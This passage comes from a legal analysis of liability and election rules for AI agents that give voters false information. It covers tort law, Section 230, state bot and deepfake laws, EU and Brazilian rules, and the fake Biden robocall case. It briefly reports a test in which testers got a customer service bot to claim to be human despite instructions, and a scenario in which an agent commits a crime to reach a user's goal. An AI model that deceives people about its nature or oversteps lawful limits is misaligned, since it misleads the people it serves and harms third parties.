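Proving harm is much harder. American courts seldom award damages for a careless statement unless it led to physical injury, property damage or financial loss, and a missed vote is none of these. In the early 1700s an English voter named Matthew Ashby won damages from officials who had refused to let him vote, and US courts have allowed similar suits. But those cases are mostly about officials who turned voters away, and courts would have to extend them considerably to cover a private group that gave out the wrong voting time by mistake.

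Each voter would also have to show that she would have voted if the text message had been correct. Some of the 600 had probably voted already, and others would have stayed home anyway. A voter who took unpaid time off to go to a closed polling place could claim the lost wages, but they would be less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

### Defective products

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia lost their case against its publisher. In a 2025 case about Character.AI, a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead over the design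 of the app, but not over the ideas it expressed.

A voter's lawyer could use that distinction to argue that the defect was a missing safeguard rather than a false sentence. The claim would probably still fail, because product liability covers injuries and property damage.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive has the same limit. It compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, so a European voter who missed an election because of a wrong poll closing time would get nothing under it. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. It also helps claimants with evidence by letting courts order companies to disclose documents and sometimes presume that a complex product was defective.

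She would have to sue under her own country's rules on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents.

### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a voter usually can't sue a social network over a user's false post.

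The law's wording gives little support for extending this protection to text that a company's own model writes. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, and a vendor whose system composes a sentence seems to be at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law doesn't protect generated text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also think it doesn't cover such text.

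A vendor's best defense is that its system only passes on what other people wrote. This could work if the agent copied a wrong closing time word for word from a county's website. It could also protect the vendor, but not the committee, if the agent repeated a false claim from a biography the committee supplied. The defense is weak in the worked case, where nobody gave the agent the wrong time.

### Wrongs that require knowledge

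Some claims don't require a financial loss but do depend on the defendant's state of mind. Suppose a campaign committee's AI agent falsely told voters that the rival candidate had been convicted of fraud. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), candidates and officials who sue for defamation have had to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A human canvasser who made up the conviction would have known it was false. If software made it up, there may be no person who knew, so the committee might be less exposed to liability than if it had used a human canvasser.

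In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that the law stop looking for intentions in software and use objective standards. Courts could presume that an AI intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or they could ask whether its behavior met a standard of reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies that design and use the AI would be responsible. Their guiding principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a machine.

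Krook makes a similar argument about criminal law. In one of his scenarios, a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. Since an AI can't have a guilty mind, there may be no one to convict. He would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge and reserve crimes of intent for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. It is now common knowledge that chatbots give false answers, so the committee would be guilty under his proposal. Criminal punishment seems excessive for an honest mistake about polling hours, even if the carelessness deserves some penalty.

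Objective standards are also hardest to adopt in politics. The Supreme Court set a demanding standard in *Sullivan* so that people could make honest mistakes in political argument without facing ruin, and a legislature can't lower it when candidates sue just because software wrote the words. This concern is weaker for statements about polling hours, which anyone can check and nobody needs to debate. Existing law can also hold some committees liable. If the staff had left the agent running after reading transcripts in which it invented criminal convictions, they would have been reckless themselves.

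### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46. The definition of AI is broad, and the three verbs would cover the developer, the vendor and the committee.

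The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the ban would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers responded in September 2025 with an amendment that preserves every other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

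The amendment bars a committee from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but the committee can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is often the same excuse. That argument should fail in the worked case, because false answers are the best-known weakness of language models. It might succeed if an agent did something truly new. The committee and the vendor could also still blame each other.

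AB 316 doesn't give voters a new right to sue either. A plaintiff must still prove every element of her claim, so a Californian who missed the election would find it as hard to prove harm as anyone else.

### Proposals to make developers liable

Several American proposals would go further and make it easier to sue the developer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The worked case might qualify, since nobody intended the wrong closing times and the voters are third parties, but only if the final text treats a false sentence as an action against the person who reads it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it would leave stronger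 state laws in place.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, has one section on developers and another on deployers. A developer would be liable if the claimant proved that it hadn't taken reasonable care in designing its product. Both sections concern harm to a "business or consumer", a phrase that fits poorly for a voter who got an unrequested text. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

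The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written model bills for states. Its product liability bill would classify the most advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the cost. A second bill would make developers strictly liable, exempt deployers, and void contracts that require others to cover a developer's losses. It covers catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that gave out 600 wrong poll closing times.

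LawAI, a legal research institute, defends strict liability for developers by arguing that it only makes them pay for the harm they cause, which they can afford if their systems do more good than harm. This assumes that developers are also paid for the good. A developer whose model correctly explains ballot measures to a million voters gets very little of the benefit, and if it had to pay for every wrong answer, it might forbid the model to discuss elections.

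### Who should pay

Economists usually recommend putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Lawmakers may also consider who profited and who has the money to pay. In the worked case, these considerations point to different parties.

| | Committee | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Can supply the right hours and test the agent | Can add one filter that protects every client's voters | Can train the model to guess less, but can't check each county's hours |
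| Profit | Votes, if the outreach works | Most of the $80,000 | About $500, if the model costs one cent per contact |
| Ability to pay | Poor, and it may close after the election | Better, especially with insurance | Usually the best |

The case for liability is strongest against the vendor, because it builds the filter once and uses it for every client, whereas each new committee would have to discover the problem for itself. The committee should also be liable, because it chose to send an agent to voters in its own name and is the only party they can identify. If both are liable in full, a voter doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. The case for holding the developer liable for ordinary errors is weaker because, although it can afford to pay, it has the least information about what the agent tells voters. That case is stronger if the developer knew of a specific defect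 and did not disclose it.

The companies can reallocate this liability by contract. Vendors often limit their liability to the fees they received, and many ask clients for an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's losses from lawsuits. These clauses don't bind voters, who can still sue either party. Chang thinks indemnities make vendor liability practical, and notes that Workday negotiates them with more than 10,000 customers. Those customers are mostly long-lived organizations, whereas an indemnity from a campaign committee that closes in December is worth little. An outreach vendor would do better to buy insurance and include the cost in its price.

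A person at home who forgot about their agent could not use that as a defense to negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have done. In California, they could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense either. They may also be unable to pay damages. If a law like the SAFE AI Act passed, the developer could be the only defendant worth suing, even though it had never heard of the person or their project.

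Whoever is liable, the 600 voters recover almost nothing as long as the law sets no dollar amount for a missed vote. A legislature could set one, as Congress did when it allowed $500 for each unwanted call. At $500 per voter, damages for the wrong closing times would total $300,000, nearly four times what the committee paid for the whole service. Vendors would then have a strong reason not to sell an agent without a filter for questions about voting.

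## Election rules written for bots and AI

Robocall law and general law predate AI agents, but since 2018 lawmakers have passed rules specifically for automated political messages. In the United States, AI disclosure laws require a notice that a machine is writing or speaking, while deepfake laws restrict realistic fake images, audio and video. The European Union divides duties among the companies and campaigns behind a message. Brazil's electoral courts can remove a winning candidate from office.

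### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has restricted bots that try to influence a vote or a purchase. It prohibits using such a bot online with the intent to hide that it is artificial, for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

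A prosecutor therefore has to prove deception about both the use of AI and the content of the message. A committee that deliberately hid its AI but argued honestly for its candidate would not break the law. In the worked case, the closing times were false but nobody knew that, so the committee and the vendor would not have broken it either.

California's bot law applies to a "person using a bot", which could mean the committee that ordered the outreach or the vendor that runs the software. Online platforms are exempt, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019).

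California's bot law probably doesn't cover text messages. It defines a bot as "an automated online account", and "online" covers public-facing websites and apps, which describes a fake social media profile much better than a phone number. NPR reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota have to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the California bot law contains no such general duty. Even online, it only offers disclosure as a way to avoid liability.

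*AB 410* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes an older California rule for voice calls. Before an automatic device plays a recording, a live person has to ask whether the recipient consents to hear it and say if it uses an artificial voice. A vendor could argue that an agent that composes its words during the call isn't playing a recording. If the rule does apply, a human has to start every call, which removes much of the reason to use an agent.

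The bot law's main section sets no penalty. Prosecutors could try to use California's general ban on unlawful business practices, but it applies more readily to a vendor than to a campaign. A separate law, AB 2355, requires committees to label political ads that AI generated or substantially altered, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. That law clearly makes the committee responsible, though a private text conversation may not count as an ad.

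AB 410, the bill the Assembly committee was analyzing, would have required every bot to disclose what it is and to answer truthfully if asked. As introduced, it placed these duties on the bot itself, although software cannot break a law. The committee proposed moving them to the person who uses the bot and adding an explicit way to enforce them. The duty to answer truthfully would have addressed a weakness found in a test by the magazine WIRED, in which testers easily got a customer service bot to claim to be human even though it had instructions to disclose that it was AI. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

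### New Jersey and North Dakota

New Jersey already has a stricter law. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), anyone who uses an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or ballot question must disclose the bot at the outset. The state doesn't have to prove intent, so a political committee that forgets the notice is liable. An earlier draft copied California's language about intent, but a Senate committee deleted it in November 2019, as the marked-up text from the New Jersey Legislature (2020) shows.

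The fine is $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that. The act doesn't specify whether each message is a separate offense, so if all 40,000 texts in the worked case went to New Jersey without a notice, the fine could be $2,500 or nearly $400 million. A court would be very unlikely to approve the higher figure. The state would also have to show that the texts came from an "online" account. It could point out that the definition includes mobile apps, but it covers only public-facing ones, and a private text conversation isn't public in the usual sense.

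A pending bill, A4729, would fill this gap. It covers software that simulates human conversation in writing or sound, so it would apply to texts and calls. *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), from the law firm O'Toole Scrivo, says the notice must come before the chatbot gives voters information about a candidate or an election, including polling hours. The fine would be $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 for each later one. As the firm describes the bill, the chatbot has to provide the notice, so it is unclear whether the campaign or the vendor would pay the fine. The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in May 2026, according to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

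The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), which passed both chambers without a vote against it, requires the label "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human". It exempts content that uses AI only to generate text, so the 40,000 texts would not need the label, contrary to NPR's description. The 10,000 calls probably would, if a voice can impersonate "a human" without copying a particular person. The new section applies regardless of intent, but it does not specify who is responsible or set a penalty of its own.

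A second North Dakota law, House Bill 1204, extends an existing ban on false political advertising to text messages and phone calls, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). But the ban applies to "knowingly false" advertisements, according to KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*, so a committee that didn't know its agent was giving out wrong closing times would have a good defense.

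Schneier and Sanders argue in *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads?* that the most useful new requirement for campaigns would be to disclose interactive AI. They write that a text from a neighbor urging them to vote for someone might mean something to them, but the same text from a campaign's bot would not. They say they could still find the bot useful for learning about a candidate if they knew it was a bot and could trust its information. The laws in California, New Jersey and North Dakota address only whether people know they are dealing with a bot, and may not cover text messages.

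### Deepfake laws

By July 2026, 31 states had passed laws on political deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others penalize distributors who should have known the content was fake. Colorado also requires a deepfake's metadata to identify the AI tool and the time of creation, which could help investigators trace it.

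Deepfake laws regulate what a message depicts, whereas AI disclosure laws require a notice about how the message was made or who is talking. An agent that texts voters in its own words doesn't depict anyone, so it can make false claims without producing a deepfake. A deepfake law is more likely to apply if the agent calls voters in a rival candidate's cloned voice.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that the person sharing it must have known it was a deepfake and intended to harm a candidate or influence the election. If an AI agent shared one, prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the campaign or the vendor had that knowledge and intent.

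Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes in 2024. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban during the lawsuit because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that the court did agree she had standing, the right to bring the case.

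X Corp., the social media company, brought its own case against the Minnesota law. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the appeal in the other case ended (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025 she rejected its argument that Section 230 overrides the law, finding that X hadn't shown the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). None of these rulings decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

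California lost two cases in August 2025. AB 2655 had required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that Section 230 overrides the law (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). He barred the state from enforcing it against X and the video platform Rumble, and did not rule on their First Amendment claims.

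Nine days later, Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The law applied to people who make and share deceptive media, and let anyone who received it sue for damages. It punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not those that might help one, and it set easier rules for some speakers than for others. Mendez applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. He agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but thought California could have relied on narrower laws, fact-checking and public education.

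His injunction protects only Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff. Another committee would have to raise the same arguments itself. California appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes a March 2026 brief that defends the ruling on AB 2655.

### What the First Amendment allows

Courts have long accepted that the law can require campaigns to identify themselves. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclaimer rules for political ads. They reasoned that disclosure helps voters judge a message and doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The government had to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest, an easier test than strict scrutiny.

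An individual has more protection when speaking anonymously about politics. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaving her name off some of the leaflets she handed out against a school tax, which were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her, because anonymity can protect unpopular speakers from retaliation and let readers judge an argument on its merits.

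Neither decision clearly covers an AI disclosure. It shows voters that a machine is talking but not who is behind it, so it reduces anonymity less than a "paid for by" notice but is also less useful for tracing the message. Mendez refused to apply the easier campaign finance test to AB 2839's labels. He held that compelled statements outside commercial speech generally face strict scrutiny, even if they are purely factual. He also wrote that the required label would "kill the joke", and on many of the satirical videos it would have filled the whole screen.

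New Jersey could answer that a few words at the start of a conversation are a much smaller burden than a label covering a video, and that an outreach agent isn't telling a joke. It could also cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a state can't make professional fundraisers recite what share of donations reaches the charity, but added in a footnote that it can make them disclose that they are professionals. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI is similar. A committee could reply that the AI notice makes voters stop listening, which is a heavier burden than its length suggests.

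These arguments assume that an agent's words are speech in the constitutional sense, which courts haven't settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output is speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the question in this case.

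A campaign committee has a better claim to First Amendment protection than a companion app, because it uses the agent to deliver its own political message. But if the agent's arguments are the committee's speech, the wrong poll closing times it gives voters seem to be the committee's speech too. A committee that invokes the First Amendment would therefore undermine the excuse that Green and Michel's account of proxy speech left open, that the committee never said those things.

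Mendez also suggested that a narrower California law might survive if it banned only demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, the kind of error in the worked case. The Supreme Court wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The 600 wrong answers fall outside that wording because they were not intended to mislead. A legislature could instead penalize careless false statements about voting, perhaps only when an organization makes them on a large scale. Such a law would be more likely to survive than a ban on careless political falsehoods in general, but it would be a test case.

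### The EU's separate duties

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, covers political advertising in any medium, whether a campaign buys it or produces it in-house. The sponsor, who pays for the advertising, must truthfully declare that it is political and supply information about itself. Companies that provide advertising services must ask for that declaration, keep records for seven years and pass the information along. The publisher, which delivers the ad, must label it as political and name the sponsor.

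In the worked case, the committee is the sponsor. The vendor provides the service and delivers the messages, so it has the duties of both a service provider and a publisher. The committee is at fault if it gives a false name, and the vendor is at fault if it leaves off the real name the committee gave. Under American disclaimer law, the committee is responsible in both cases.

Fines can reach 6 percent of a party's annual income, budget or turnover. If $80,000 were the committee's whole budget, its maximum fine would be $4,800.

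The regulation also restricts how campaigns choose recipients. Online political ads may use personal data for targeting only if the data came from the person and that person explicitly agreed to this use. They may not use profiling based on political opinions or other sensitive data. An agent that picks "undecided voters" from a purchased file would violate all three requirements. However, the restrictions cover online advertising and might not apply to an ordinary phone call.

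The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also applies. Its Article 50, in force since August 2026, requires a provider to design a system that talks to people so that they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the worked case that is the vendor, since the developer supplied only the underlying model. The vendor can't let its clients decide whether to tell people they are talking to AI, as Convos reportedly does.

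The act also classifies AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. The category excludes tools that voters never encounter, such as software for organizing a campaign's logistics. An outreach agent qualifies because its purpose is to persuade voters. Its provider will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. A vendor that adapts a general-purpose model to persuade voters takes on the provider's duties and can't leave them to the model's developer.

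These high-risk duties come closer than any American rule to requiring someone to check what an agent tells voters about poll closing times. Assigning that work in advance would help narrow the gap in active responsibility, but lawmakers postponed the duties to December 2027. Fines for breaching them or Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

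### Brazil's sanctions on candidates

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes campaign rules as well as deciding election cases, added rules on AI in February 2024. Whoever is responsible for campaign material must disclose synthetic images and sound and name the technology used. The same duty applies to chatbots and avatars that talk to voters for a campaign. These bots and avatars may not pretend to be the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks these rules, the court can order the content or the service taken down.

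Another provision bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false facts and could damage the election. It also bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted agreed. Violations count as abuse of power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. Under Brazil's election law, a candidate who benefited from serious abuse can lose office even if they took no part in it, but the eight-year ban on running applies only to people who contributed to it.

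The risk of losing a win in court gives candidates a strong reason to supervise their agents, and the penalty works even if the campaign has no money left. It can also be unfair, because an innocent candidate could lose the election over a reckless supporter's actions, and judges would overturn the choice of voters whom nobody misled. Courts limit this unfairness by considering how serious the abuse was, so 600 messages with the wrong poll closing time would matter more in a small town than in a presidential race.

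The outreach in the worked case would break Brazil's rules even if the agent said nothing false. The court bans campaigning by telemarketing at any hour and mass messages to people who haven't consented. It also expects candidates and parties to verify the information in their campaign material with reasonable certainty, even if it comes from someone else. A candidate whose agent made up the closing times would have trouble showing that anyone had verified them.

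### Whom each rule holds responsible

| Rule | Responsible party | Mental element | Penalty | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Intent to mislead and knowing deception | None in the main section | Probably no violation |
| New Jersey bot law | Whoever uses the bot | None | $2,500 to $10,000 per offense | A violation if the messages lack a notice and count as online |
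| New Jersey bill A4729 | Unclear | None mentioned | $6,000, then $12,000 | Would require a notice on texts and calls |
| North Dakota HB 1167 | Nobody named | None | None in the section | Calls probably need a label; texts don't |
| Minnesota deepfake law | Whoever shares the deepfake | Knowledge and intent | Criminal | No violation |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsor, service provider and publisher, each for its own duties | None for a basic breach | Up to 6 percent of income, budget or turnover | Committee and vendor both have duties |
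| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | None for a basic breach | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Vendor must build in the notice; oversight duties start in December 2027 |
| Brazil's court rules | Candidate or party, and others who took part | None for a candidate who benefited from serious abuse | Removal of content; loss of registration or office | Unlawful outreach; the candidate is at risk if the abuse was serious |

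The committee could comply with all the American AI disclosure rules by having its agent open with "I'm an AI assistant" and, on calls in North Dakota, the exact label the state requires. The 600 voters would still hear the wrong closing time. The notice might even weaken their claims. Warnings helped OpenAI in the Walters case, and the committee could argue that voters who knew they were talking to a machine should have checked the closing time. That argument is weaker if the notice discloses that the agent is AI but doesn't warn that it may be wrong about voting.

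In the variant, the person at home is the bot's user and would have to give the notice New Jersey requires if the agent posts online, even if they have forgotten about the agent. California's law would not apply without proof of deliberate deception. In the EU, Regulation 2024/900 excludes political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities. Neither exemption clearly covers a machine that contacts thousands of strangers. The person would also have the best claim to McIntyre's protection, though McIntyre handed out her leaflets herself outside a school meeting.

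## The fake Biden robocall and what happened to each party

Courts and regulators have rarely applied these rules to a real political message made with AI. The fullest test so far is a January 2024 robocall in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their presidential primary. The call involved no AI agent. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, chose the words, the voters and the caller ID number, and other people and companies carried out his instructions.

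### How the calls went out

Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer asked the robocall company Voice Broadcasting on Friday, January 19, to make about 25,000 calls that Sunday evening. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans who knew how to use AI. The magician cloned Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs and sent back two recordings just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

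The recording used "malarkey", one of Biden's favorite words, and told voters to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Kramer had Voice Broadcasting display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was treasurer of a super PAC that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name because he wasn't on the ballot. Kramer found her number in the group's public FEC filing.

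Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, using equipment from Life Corporation, which has the same owner. Life passed some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 onto the public phone network. Strangers began calling Sullivan to ask about the message or to be taken off the call list.

The next morning Kramer texted the magician a news story about the calls and added "shhhhhhh". Kramer later told him nobody could trace the calls. But investigators traced them from Lingo to Life and Voice Broadcasting, and then to Kramer. The magician told his story to NBC News in February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

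### The phone company

Lingo was the first to settle. Phone companies attach a digitally signed rating to a call to tell other carriers how far to trust the caller ID. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller.

Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A-level attestation based on a one-page form from 2021, in which Life had promised that it would identify its customers and that they had the right to use the numbers. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the FCC objected that Lingo had left all the checking to Life. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls its staff had verified.

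Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), issued in August, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million in four installments. It admitted the facts but not that it had broken the rule. For three years, it may give the top caller ID attestation, an A, only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself assigned, and it must collect documents proving who its business customers are. The FCC had made a more serious threat in February, when it told other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with illegal calls within 48 hours.

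The law firm Perkins Coie noted in *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) that nothing in the settlement indicates that Lingo knew what the calls were about. Even so, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, more than anyone else in the case has agreed to pay.

### Why the calling companies couldn't get out of the lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting group, and three voters who had received the call on their home landlines sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. They brought claims under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and two New Hampshire laws on political calls. Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the case.

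In March 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe of the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to dismiss the claims against the companies (*Order*, 2025). At this stage a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true, so he decided only that the companies would be liable if the plaintiffs proved those facts.

The companies first argued that they weren't liable under the TCPA because they hadn't "initiated" the calls. McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that they hadn't. The argument still failed because, under the FCC's 2013 and 2015 tests, a company that didn't place a call itself can be liable, depending on what it knew and did. He added that the plaintiffs might prove that the companies had initiated some of the calls, since the FCC had used that word about Voice Broadcasting.

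The best evidence of what Voice Broadcasting knew was its suggestion that Kramer add a final sentence, in a different voice, explaining how to get off the calling list. In McAuliffe's view, this "strongly implies" that the company was familiar with the message and had noticed that it lacked an opt-out. The companies said that Kramer alone was responsible for the content, but at least one of them had helped edit it.

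This gives companies an awkward incentive not to listen to their clients' recordings, because not listening leaves less evidence against them. The 2015 test doesn't remove this incentive, since a platform that doesn't listen may not know that a client is breaking the law. The suggestion shows that somebody knew the words, and perhaps recognized the voice, but not that they knew Biden hadn't approved the recording or that the number was Sullivan's. Kramer has said that the company knew nothing of his scheme, and a trial might have settled whether that was true.

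The companies also argued that the TCPA doesn't require consent for political calls to landlines. McAuliffe didn't decide whether a fake message from a president counts as a political call. Even exempt calls need a working opt-out, and the one in this message sent people to the personal phone of a woman who had nothing to do with the calls. The recording also told listeners to press two, which McAuliffe didn't discuss. That instruction would have come too late, because callers must offer the opt-out within two seconds of identifying themselves, and Kramer never identified himself.

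The Voting Rights Act prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing a person for voting, or attempting to do so. The companies replied that the call was misinformation at most, and that the three voters had recognized the fake and voted anyway. McAuliffe held that an unsuccessful attempt is enough, and that a threat doesn't have to be violent. In his view, the call threatened Democrats by telling them that if they voted in the primary, they would lose their vote in November and help Donald Trump.

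The first half of that is persuasive, since a voter who believed the message had something to fear. The second half is harder to accept, because campaigns often warn people that voting a certain way will help the other side. Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under this part of the act, and the New Hampshire court later assumed that they can without deciding the question.

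No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the companies settled within two months. In the *Consent Judgment* (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". The judgment includes no damages, and each side paid its own lawyers. A month later the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin*, which freed trial courts to reject the FCC tests that McAuliffe had used.

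The judgment requires the companies to get a signed statement for each caller ID and to have an employee listen to every recording before the calls go out. If the employee finds a false number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund and alert the authorities. These checks would probably have stopped Kramer's calls. Reviewing recordings wouldn't work for an AI agent's live calls, because there is no recording to approve beforehand.

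### Kramer's acquittal, fine and default

New Hampshire tried Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He could have gone to prison for decades, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts, as NHPR reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

News accounts report Kramer's defense but not the jurors' reasons. According to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI and called the plan "my one good deed this year". He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Biden's absence from the ballot may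 also have made jurors doubt that Kramer had impersonated a candidate.

Neither argument is strong on the facts. The party seated New Hampshire's delegates at its convention, so the vote had some effect. A person who deceives voters in order to warn the public still intends to deceive them. Kramer's silence is also hard to reconcile with an intent to warn the public, as is the magician's account that Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Still, the prosecutor had to persuade every juror beyond reasonable doubt and failed, even though Kramer admitted arranging the calls.

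The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Its staff checked a sample of 3,000 calls. The FCC set a base fine of $1,000 per call, then doubled it because his conduct was deliberate and harmful. The legal maximum for that sample was about $42 million.

The FCC fined Kramer for the false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids anyone from knowingly causing caller ID to show false information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) says the AI voice was not the basis for the proposed fine against either Kramer or Lingo. The FCC also did not accuse them of breaking the TCPA, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). It treated the cloned voice as evidence of Kramer's intent. If he had played the same recording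 from his own number, the Truth in Caller ID Act wouldn't have applied.

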